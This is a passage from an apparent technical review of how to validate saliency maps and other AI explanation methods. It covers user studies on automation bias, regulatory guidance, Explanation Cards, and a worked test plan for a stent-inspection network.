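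*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* shows how difficult it can be to tell whether the network or the saliency method is responsible when a heatmap disagrees with experts. It compared heatmaps of the optic disc with the areas that doctors examine for glaucoma. The two agreed for glaucoma images from the researchers' own dataset but not for images from other sources, on which the networks were also somewhat less accurate. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned features that did not generalise, but acknowledge that saturation, a known weakness of gradient methods, could also have caused the disagreement.

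Chapagai and colleagues have better evidence about what caused one mismatch. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM's results correlated only weakly with those of LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62). Grad-CAM was probably at least partly the cause, though LIME and SHAP could share an error.

They also tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct decision. They scored each map by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest area by the share of the image that the area covers, so a uniform map scores 1. They calculated these scores for two networks trained at one American hospital, then applied the networks to X-rays from another American hospital and two in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, so a reliable warning sign would have been useful.

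The map score added almost nothing to the network's own confidence as a way to separate right findings from wrong ones. Adding it to a detector based on confidence improved the detector's performance by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, once the researchers adjusted for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest accompanied wrong findings slightly more often at the original hospital, but correct findings more often in Vietnam. Keeping only the more confident half of that network's Vietnamese findings reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

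Part of the explanation is mathematical. Many convolutional networks compute their score by averaging each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells and adding the averages with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$. The order of the two steps makes no difference:

$$S=b+\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\Big)=b+\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac1Z\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The last bracket is a cell's Grad-CAM value before the method removes negative values. The map is therefore the score spread over the grid, and as Chapagai and colleagues note, it is not independent evidence about the decision. If the network mistakes a shadow for a lesion, the map will show a strong score at the shadow.

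If a heatmap is meant to locate defects, Arun and colleagues recommend training a model to locate them instead. This would also make validation easier for the stent manufacturer. If a network is trained to outline scratches, its output can be compared with a known correct answer for every test photograph, so the manufacturer can set an acceptance criterion as it does for the inspection itself. The outlines would not explain why the inspection network rejected a part, and the instructions for use should not suggest that they do.

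### From planted features to the deployed model

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" by training models that must use certain known features and checking whether the planned explanation method highlights them. If the method fails, that is strong evidence against it, at least for that kind of feature. It is harder to generalize from a success, because SHAP's results depended heavily on the type of alteration, and in Siegel and colleagues' study the best method changed with the type of image.

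A network trained on random labels also has only one thing to learn, while the stent network may combine scratches, glare and the shape of the mesh. Zhou and colleagues examined this by keeping more of the original labels, which made the birds informative again. When the alteration was a watermark, SHAP's attribution shifted towards the birds, as it should have. With the other kinds of alteration, even SHAP showed no such trend.

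The manufacturer can reduce the gap by using its own photographs and network design, and by planting marks that resemble plausible faults, such as glare, a dimmer corner or traces of image compression. It should include faint marks and report each type separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on one type. Suppose the manufacturer requires 80% of the attribution to fall on marks that cover 5% of the image, and the method passes on 20 out of 20 independently trained networks. By the formula used for the stent inspection, that gives 95% confidence that the method would pass on at least 86% of networks trained in the same way. This result does not cover the deployed network, which was trained without the mark and may have learned a type of shortcut that the test did not include.

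## Experiments with people who use the explanations

A provider can test usefulness more directly than faithfulness. One group of people sees the model's predictions, another sees the same predictions with explanations, and researchers count the correct decisions each group makes. On average, explanations improve accuracy slightly, and there is little evidence that they help people notice the model's mistakes. A few experiments have found larger gains, including one at a factory whose inspection task resembles the stent manufacturer's.

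### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect people from a model that makes systematic errors. In their 2023 *JAMA* study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians also saw heatmaps. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

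Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with AI, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, means they may also have had no effect or made matters slightly worse. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

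A faulty model misled some clinicians even when its heatmap exposed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age, such as low bone density. Its heatmap clearly marked irrelevant areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that it marks the wrong areas and conclude that the prediction is unreliable, but could just as easily assume that the heatmap is imprecise.

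### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the board differed from a flawless one. In a second experiment with the same design, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one.

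| Result | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on sound and faulty cases, by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group worked more slowly with heatmaps, and factory workers took about five seconds per board with or without them.

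The last row matters most for human oversight. With heatmaps, factory workers caught more of the AI's mistakes, but radiologists caught fewer. The radiologists still did better overall because they accepted correct predictions more often, which reduced their false alarms but did not help them find more lesions.

Both figures for overruled mistakes are less certain than the number of participants suggests. The published accuracy rates imply that the AI was wrong on only about five of the 200 circuit boards and about five of the 50 X-rays. Dozens of people judged those images, but the results could have been different if the AI had made other mistakes. Senoner and colleagues report a significant difference for the factory but give no significance test for the radiologists' decline.

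### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Studies of explanations often measure different things and describe all of them as benefits. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) define trust as an attitude: the belief that a system will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how much the system influences what the person does. Accuracy is a property of the resulting decision. A person can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it heavily and still make the wrong decision.

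In their experiment, nine sonographers and a junior doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They did so three times: alone, with the model's estimate, and with the estimate plus an explanation that compared the image with parts of images from the training data. For numerical estimates like these, reliance can be measured as the weight of advice,

$$\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

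A clinician who first says 200 days, learns that the model says 220 and settles on 213 has a weight of advice of 0.65.

| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction clearly reduced the error. Of the changes in the last column, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. Trust did not change significantly, though most of the answers leaned towards less trust. Some participants did worse with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

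In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI without improving accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong.

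For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula connects reliance with accuracy. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, people follow a share $a$ of its correct predictions, and they overrule a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

For the radiologists, $p$ was about 0.9. Heatmaps raised $a$ from 0.724 to 0.821 and lowered $b$ from 0.577 to 0.508, so the share of correct decisions rose from about 71% to 79%. If $a$ and $b$ stayed the same, heatmaps would lower that share when the AI was right in fewer than about 42% of cases. Few hospitals would buy a model that inaccurate, but a model that is good overall can still be that poor for a particular group of patients or type of finding, as Chapagai and colleagues' results for positive findings on chest X-rays suggest. The calculation treats all errors as equal, although a missed lesion is usually worse than a false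 alarm.

### What automation bias requires

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses people's over-reliance on a system's output, so the most relevant number is $b$, the share of wrong predictions that people overrule. A provider also has to report $a$, because an inspector who overruled everything would catch every mistake. Trust scores cannot replace either number, because an explanation that makes people trust a faulty model more worsens this over-reliance. Average accuracy is not enough either, since it rose for the radiologists while $b$ fell.

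People can be strongly biased toward an AI's suggestions even when it gives no explanations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The researchers had simulated the AI and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the size of the effect may be different in ordinary practice.

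*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends detecting this bias by recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. These records distinguish cases in which the AI's result led a clinician to correct a mistake from those in which it led a clinician to abandon a correct answer. A stent manufacturer could record the same three items for its inspectors.

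Few studies of explanations measure what happens when the AI is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of those six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter overreliance, such as contrasting arguments for different diagnoses. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the AI's classification in 86% of the deliberately misclassified cases.

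A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), did distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Explanations in words increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice and overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations also made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI overall, and this effect did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so there was no sign that they helped people decide when to follow it.

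### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the largest recent synthesis, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI with explanations did better than people who had no AI. They did only slightly better than people who saw the AI's predictions alone, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effect. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues found no effect of explanations beyond that of the predictions.

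Results in medicine are just as divided. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. This count weights small and large studies equally, but it suggests that explanations don't reliably help.

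Explanations affect trust more consistently. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. A manufacturer that asks inspectors whether they like its heatmaps can therefore expect favorable answers, whether or not the heatmaps improve inspection.

A small average gain can hide large differences between people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change. A provider that reported only the average would not know that about a quarter of its users had done worse.

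### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of control group. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, so the maps may have contributed nothing to the improvement over unaided surgeons. Yet the review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its 23 positive results for decision-making, so that total overstates the evidence for explanations.

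Some experiments cannot detect harm because the AI in them never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed clinicians only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When the advice is always correct, accuracy depends entirely on how often people follow it, and anything that makes the AI more persuasive will look like an improvement.

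The person using the explanation also has to be able to check what it marks. If a heatmap highlights a spot on a circuit board in red, the worker can see whether a component is missing there. If the component is there and looks sound, the worker has good reason to overrule the AI. A faint shadow on an X-ray is much harder to judge, and a radiologist who is unsure about it may defer to a map that marks it. This would explain why heatmaps helped people catch mistakes in the factory but not in the radiology task, although Senoner and colleagues did not test this.

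When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. Anyone who knew where to look could apparently see the defects.

Even someone who can check a highlighted region may be unable to check the decision based on it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about an AI system that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and so catch local errors, but it did not let them assess how the system got from the lesions to a cancer stage. A stent inspector has a similar problem when the red patch marks a real scratch but the decision depends on whether the scratch is deep enough to matter.

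*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to predict such differences. It treats an explanation as information and estimates how much that information could improve the decisions of someone who used it perfectly, given what that person already knows. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained almost nothing they had not already taken into account, so it is unsurprising that the explanations did not help. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. For stents, this might mean showing heatmaps for hairline scratches, which inspectors often overlook, but not for bent struts, which they never miss.

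Experiments in which people have little to do except look at the AI's output may exaggerate its influence, whether helpful or harmful. In the only study in Ud Din and colleagues' review that tested explanations during live care, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### Predicting what the model will do

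An explanation can also be useful by teaching people how a model behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured this with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without any maps, so a map could not reveal the answer. The researchers scored each method by dividing its group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without maps. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

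| Map seen during training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly, because a map that marks the snow makes the rule easy to guess. For the leaves, the significant gains came from gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. None of the methods helped with the foxes, where the model had misclassified half of the images and participants had to work out when it would fail. That task is the closest of the three to an inspector's decision on whether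 to overrule a rejection.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they could mark a fox's ears but not show which ear shape the model associates with each species. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three tasks are limited evidence for this conclusion, but it fits the stent factory's hardest problem, which is telling a scratch from a harmless reflection that looks almost the same.

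### Usefulness without faithfulness

Colin and colleagues also compared their scores with the results of deletion tests. Methods that did well on deletion were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. A provider therefore cannot use a good deletion score in place of an experiment with users. The result does not prove that faithfulness is irrelevant to usefulness, because deletion tests are themselves unreliable.

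A provider also cannot infer from a good result with users that an explanation is faithful to the model. In a study led from Johns Hopkins University, 220 physicians each reviewed eight chest X-rays, with correct AI advice for six and incorrect advice for two. Some saw local explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians with local explanations were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those with global ones. When it was incorrect, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with local explanations also agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was correct. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

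But there was no AI. Three radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the examples, and an earlier panel had written the advice. The boxes did not describe any model, yet they outperformed the examples when the advice was correct.

The factory result also leaves open whether workers benefited from an explanation of the quality score or from having the defect pointed out. The heatmaps directed them to unusual places on a circuit board, which is useful even if the score depended on something else. A third group, given boxes from a separate program trained to locate defects, would have shown which explanation was right. Conversely, the heatmaps that marked areas outside the lungs in Jabbour's study seem to have been broadly right about the biased model, but they did not reliably protect the clinicians who saw them.

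Colin and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness, because participants had to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one, and maps that didn't depend on the model gave them little or no help. But an unfaithful map can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose a pale sky appears in every snowy photograph and in no others, and the map marks the sky although the model uses the snow. People who learn to look for a pale sky will predict the model's answers perfectly until they see a photograph of snow under a dark sky.

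## Current practice and proposed validation procedures

Regulators and reviewers of medical AI expect manufacturers to think about explanations, but their published guidance leaves each manufacturer to decide when an explanation is good enough. Researchers have proposed cards that state what a reader may conclude from an explanation, and scores that rank explanation methods against the AI Act's requirements. Neither is an acceptance test, but a manufacturer can build one by adding parts of this work to ordinary inspection practice.

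### What regulators and reviewers ask

The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with industry to study the regulatory problems of real AI products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, published by the MHRA, summarises a March 2025 workshop on explainability. It records participants' views and is not official policy.

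The participants examined OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from a patient's records, and another matches those facts to treatments. The developers explain the system with a written statement for general readers and a chart of the steps behind each suggestion. The participants also discussed SHAP charts, such as one showing which words in clinical reports most affected the extraction. Some objected that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining.

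Workshop participants suggested judging such charts by comparing several explanation methods and checking whether clinicians find the results plausible. Both checks are weak, because methods can share an error and an unfaithful explanation can look plausible. Two other recommendations are more useful: manufacturers should test explanation tools carefully with end users, and the MHRA should consider separate criteria for each group of users. The workshop proposed no values for those criteria. The MHRA report also cites BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to risk management for medical machine learning. Under this guide, a manufacturer that cannot fully explain an opaque system should justify this and reduce the resulting risks. A manufacturer whose heatmaps fail their tests could therefore document the failure and rely on other safeguards.

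In the EU, two associations of notified bodies for medical devices published a list of questions for manufacturers, Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). Several concern explanations:

- Why did the manufacturer not use a simpler, more interpretable model?
- Has it considered showing which features drove an individual decision, and how far they would have to change to alter it?
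- To what extent do the results rest on causal relationships?
- Could users misunderstand the explanation?
- Do users check the results or trust the product blindly?

The question about individual decisions is aimed mainly at tabular data, and a manufacturer only has to "consider" it. The notified bodies cite a standard or law for most of their questions, but not for this one or the one about simpler models. The causal question is labelled "explainable AI", but a SHAP chart or heatmap cannot answer it because it shows what the model uses, which may be a suppressor with no link to the disease.

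The last question is the most demanding, because a manufacturer must observe users to answer it. The notified bodies place it under usability validation and refer to EN 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices. The questionnaire is not mandatory and does not yet cover the AI Act's specific requirements. It applies to medical devices, so the stent manufacturer could use its questions for the inspection network but would not have to answer them.

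### The FDA's drafts

Zanon Diaz and colleagues contrast draft FDA guidance with the European standards because the guidance does not mention explanation tools. However, it concerns AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products, so it is weak evidence of what the FDA expects from device manufacturers. It was also not yet final when their paper appeared in August 2025.

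The FDA published a separate draft for devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), in the same month as the drug draft. The device draft describes what companies should submit to sell a device that contains AI. It has appendices on transparency, performance validation and usability evaluation, so the FDA does consider how people understand a device, even though the drug draft does not mention explanation tools.

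The device draft is labelled "Not for Implementation", and in February 2026 it was still on the FDA's list of guidance to finalise. In a briefing from the same month, *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the law firm Covington warned that companies hoping for more comprehensive AI policy would have to wait. Readers can easily confuse the draft with the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final and deals with planned changes to AI in devices.

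Neither draft covers the stent network, which is production software and falls under the FDA's guidance on software assurance. But a company that sells a device with a built-in heatmap could follow the suggestion in the FDA's device draft to contact the agency early about any plan to validate the device by a novel method.

### What practitioners report

For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI development between December 2024 and March 2025. Several complained that the AI Act does not define what counts as a transparent or interpretable system. One considered tools like SHAP too technical for most end users, and others said that few companies have the staff to use them properly. Some feared that companies would respond to vague rules with superficial explanations that satisfy an auditor but don't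 help anyone.

Two of the experts described a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and one called it fundamental. The MHRA report, drawing on the regulator's earlier work, calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. Both claims are too general to guide a manufacturer, which can train an interpretable model on its own data and measure the difference in accuracy.

Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people and interviewed eight experts, so the interviews show what some practitioners worry about but not how common those worries are. They grouped the answers under twelve topics, none of which is how to test whether an explanation is correct. The experts wanted clearer rules, explanations suited to each audience, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials like the AI Airlock) to try out ways of complying. A sandbox would be a sensible place to develop an acceptance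 test for explanations, but the companies and regulators would still have to decide what a correct explanation is.

### The 299-trial rule

Device manufacturers already have a standard formula for turning a quality claim into a test, $n=\lceil\ln(1-C)/\ln R\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of trials required without a miss. Showing a reliability $R$ of 99% with a confidence $C$ of 95% takes 299 trials. Zanon Diaz and colleagues note that other statistical plans allow some misses but need larger samples. The table shows the numbers for 95% confidence.

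| Reliability to show | Trials if no miss is allowed | Trials if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The rule is strict. A network that catches 99.5% of defects exceeds the requirement but would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time.

Every trial here must use a defective stent, because the system can only miss a defect that exists. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite the recommendation that defective parts make up 25% to 50% of the test set, so a test with 299 defective stents needs roughly 600 to 1,200 stents in total. The defects should include borderline cases, and manufacturers may make artificial defects if real ones are scarce. In that case, the result applies to real scratches only to the extent that the artificial ones resemble them.

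The formula works for a heatmap once someone defines a failure, but the result depends on that definition. For example, the network rejected the stent with a score of 0.93, mainly because of glare from a clamp, while the map was red on a scratch. This mismatch would count as a failure under some definitions but not others.

| Definition of a correct map | Result for this stent |
|---|---|
| The red patch overlaps the defect that an inspector outlined | Pass |
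| Retouching the red patch brings the score below the rejection threshold | Fail, because the score is still 0.91 |
| The red patch stays in place when the lamp dims slightly | Fail, because it moves to the clamp |

Under the overlap definition, the manufacturer could get 299 correct maps out of 299 from a method that never shows what the network used. The arithmetic would be sound, but it would show that the maps are plausible, not faithful.

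### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards, which require the provider to work out where an explanation holds instead of leaving readers, such as applicants or doctors, to guess.

Their loan card explains a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a set of old loan records. The tree refused an applicant who had no savings. The counterfactual advice is to open a savings account and save 100 DM (the data predate the euro). The card adds four pieces of information:

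- The advice also holds for larger savings, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is surprising, and nobody could have guessed it from the counterfactual alone.

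Two guarantees support the card. Let $x_0$ be the applicant, $x_C$ the suggested change of circumstances, $f$ the model's score and $t$ the score needed for approval. The counterfactual is stable if there is a box of values around $x_C$ in which every applicant is approved:

$$f(x)\ge t\quad\text{for all } l<x<u.$$

The advice is stable around the input if there is a box around $x_0$ in which every applicant is refused, but would be approved after making the same change:

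$$f(x)<t\le f\big(x+(x_C-x_0)\big).$$

For a decision tree, software can find both boxes exactly. The splits leading to a leaf set limits on the features, and everyone within those limits gets the same decision. The leaf that contains $x_C$ is therefore the approval box. To find the box around the applicant, the software shifts the approval box back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's leaf. A guarantee for either box is enough to make the counterfactual informative in the sense of their earlier theorems.

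A decision tree is the easiest case, because a bank that uses one could show the applicant the relevant branch. Large ensembles and neural networks have no single branch to show, so a guaranteed box is harder to find and may be very small. Günther and colleagues accept this because even a tiny box on the card shows the applicant that the advice is fragile.

Another problem with the loan card is that its list of changes that could alter the decision ends in "etc.", so a 26-year-old who needs a year to save cannot tell whether turning 27 matters. The bank could fix this by listing every feature that has a limit in the approval box. It should also give the advice an expiry date, because the guarantee lapses when the bank retrains the model.

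Their other card explains a heart-disease model to a doctor. In their example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while patients aged 53 have values near zero. The doctor can't conclude from this that the model would give the patient a higher risk at 53, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

To check whether the SHAP plot can be used to predict the effect of age, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age while keeping everything else fixed, and records the change in the prediction. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines around the SHAP values. If moving from 43 to 53 raised one patient's score by 0.05 and lowered another's by 0.20, the lines would be far apart, and the doctor should not use the plot for this purpose.

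Günther and colleagues obtained a usable plot for one patient and a misleading one for another from the same boosted-tree model. A bank or hospital therefore can't validate SHAP once for a model and assume every explanation is safe to read in this way. The dotted lines are also weaker evidence than the boxes on the loan card, because they cover only the patients the software tried, and another patient in the same region could fall outside them. There is no agreed limit on how far apart the lines may be.

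Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether cards reduce misreadings to future research. They designed the cards for tabular data and mention a related proposal for images, the saliency cards of Boggust and colleagues. A card for a stent heatmap would need a statement verified by the manufacturer, which the loan card's guarantees do not provide.

### Compliance scores

To help providers choose an explanation method, Sovrano and colleagues rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and decide which of these properties each part of the AI Act requires. A method gets no score for an article if it produces the wrong kind of explanation. LIME, for example, explains single decisions, so it gets no score for the general documentation under Article 11.

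The score groups the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Within each group $p$, it takes a weighted average of the ratings $q_s$, divided by 5:

$$w_p=\frac{\sum_s\lambda_s\,q_s/5}{\sum_s\lambda_s},$$

where the weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. The final score is the plain average of the groups. For Article 86, which covers Alice's right to an explanation, their ratings give these results. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build if-then rules.

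| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors rank second even though they are rated 1 out of 5 for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. Their short rules get full marks for complexity, which offsets the low stability rating in the average. Alice would gain little from a short list of reasons that changed each time the bank produced it. A minimum rating for every mandatory property would prevent high ratings on other properties from making up for this instability.

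SHAP's first place depends on ratings that are open to dispute. It gets 5 out of 5 for not highlighting irrelevant features, but it gave a non-zero value to a guarantor who had no bearing on Alice's refusal. Lowering its two faithfulness ratings from 5 to 3 would reduce its score to 0.67, just below that of anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the rankings did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they kept the ratings fixed in this check.

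They state that the scores are not proof of legal compliance and plan to test them in real deployments. The scores also describe methods in general, so two banks that use SHAP get the same 0.80 even if one has a simple model and the other has one with many interactions. A provider could use the scores to draw up a shortlist and then test those methods on its own system. The shortlist would be incomplete for the stent network because the ten scored methods do not include Grad-CAM or other methods that need access to a network's internals.

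### A procedure for the stent inspection

The table shows a test plan for the stent heatmap, based on these proposals, test methods in the research literature and normal inspection practice. The figures are examples.

| Step | What the manufacturer might write | Is there an agreed criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | "The network would have passed this stent if the marked area had been flawless" | No standard wording |
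| Choose the tests | Replace the marked area and run the network again, with controls | No |
| Set the thresholds | The claim holds for at least 90% of rejections | No |
| Draw the sample | 29 rejected stents without a failure, for 95% confidence | Yes, once the threshold is fixed |
| Test with users | Inspectors overrule more wrong rejections with the map than without it | No required size of benefit |
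| Repeat after changes | Run the plan again after retraining | Yes for the network, no for the map |

The validation plan should state a claim that can be tested. "The red area shows why the network rejected the stent" is too vague. The wording in the table can be tested, since the manufacturer can replace the marked area with a flawless one and see how the network responds. The plan also has to limit the size of the marked area, for example to 2% of the photograph, because a map that covered the whole stent would pass every time. The instructions for use should state that the claim concerns only the network's behaviour and does not tell the inspector whether the network treated the marked area as a scratch or a reflection.

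**Choosing the tests.** In the main test, the manufacturer replaces the area marked by the map with the same area from a photograph of a flawless stent and checks whether the rejection is reversed. Pasting can leave a visible seam, which the network might treat as a defect, so the manufacturer should also paste patches into images of good stents and confirm that they still pass. A second control replaces an unmarked area of the same size on the rejected stent. If that reverses the rejection just as often, the map has not identified an area that particularly affects the decision. When a stent has two scratches and either is enough for a rejection, a map that marks only one will fail the main test. The manufacturer has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a failure of the map.

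Tests that need fewer resources can rule out a bad method before this stage. The manufacturer can randomise the network's weights or train networks that must use a planted mark. It can also dim the lamp to see whether the saliency map changes while the score stays the same. Researchers have not agreed on which of these tests a provider should use or how to combine their results.

The manufacturer should base the reliability threshold for the saliency map on how the map is used, not copy the inspection's 99%. If inspectors use the map only to find marks more quickly, a wrong map wastes a few seconds. If they use it to overrule rejections, a wrong map could help a defective stent reach a patient, and 90% may be far too low. The manufacturer must justify the threshold in its risk assessment and fix it, along with the colour scale and software version, before seeing any results.

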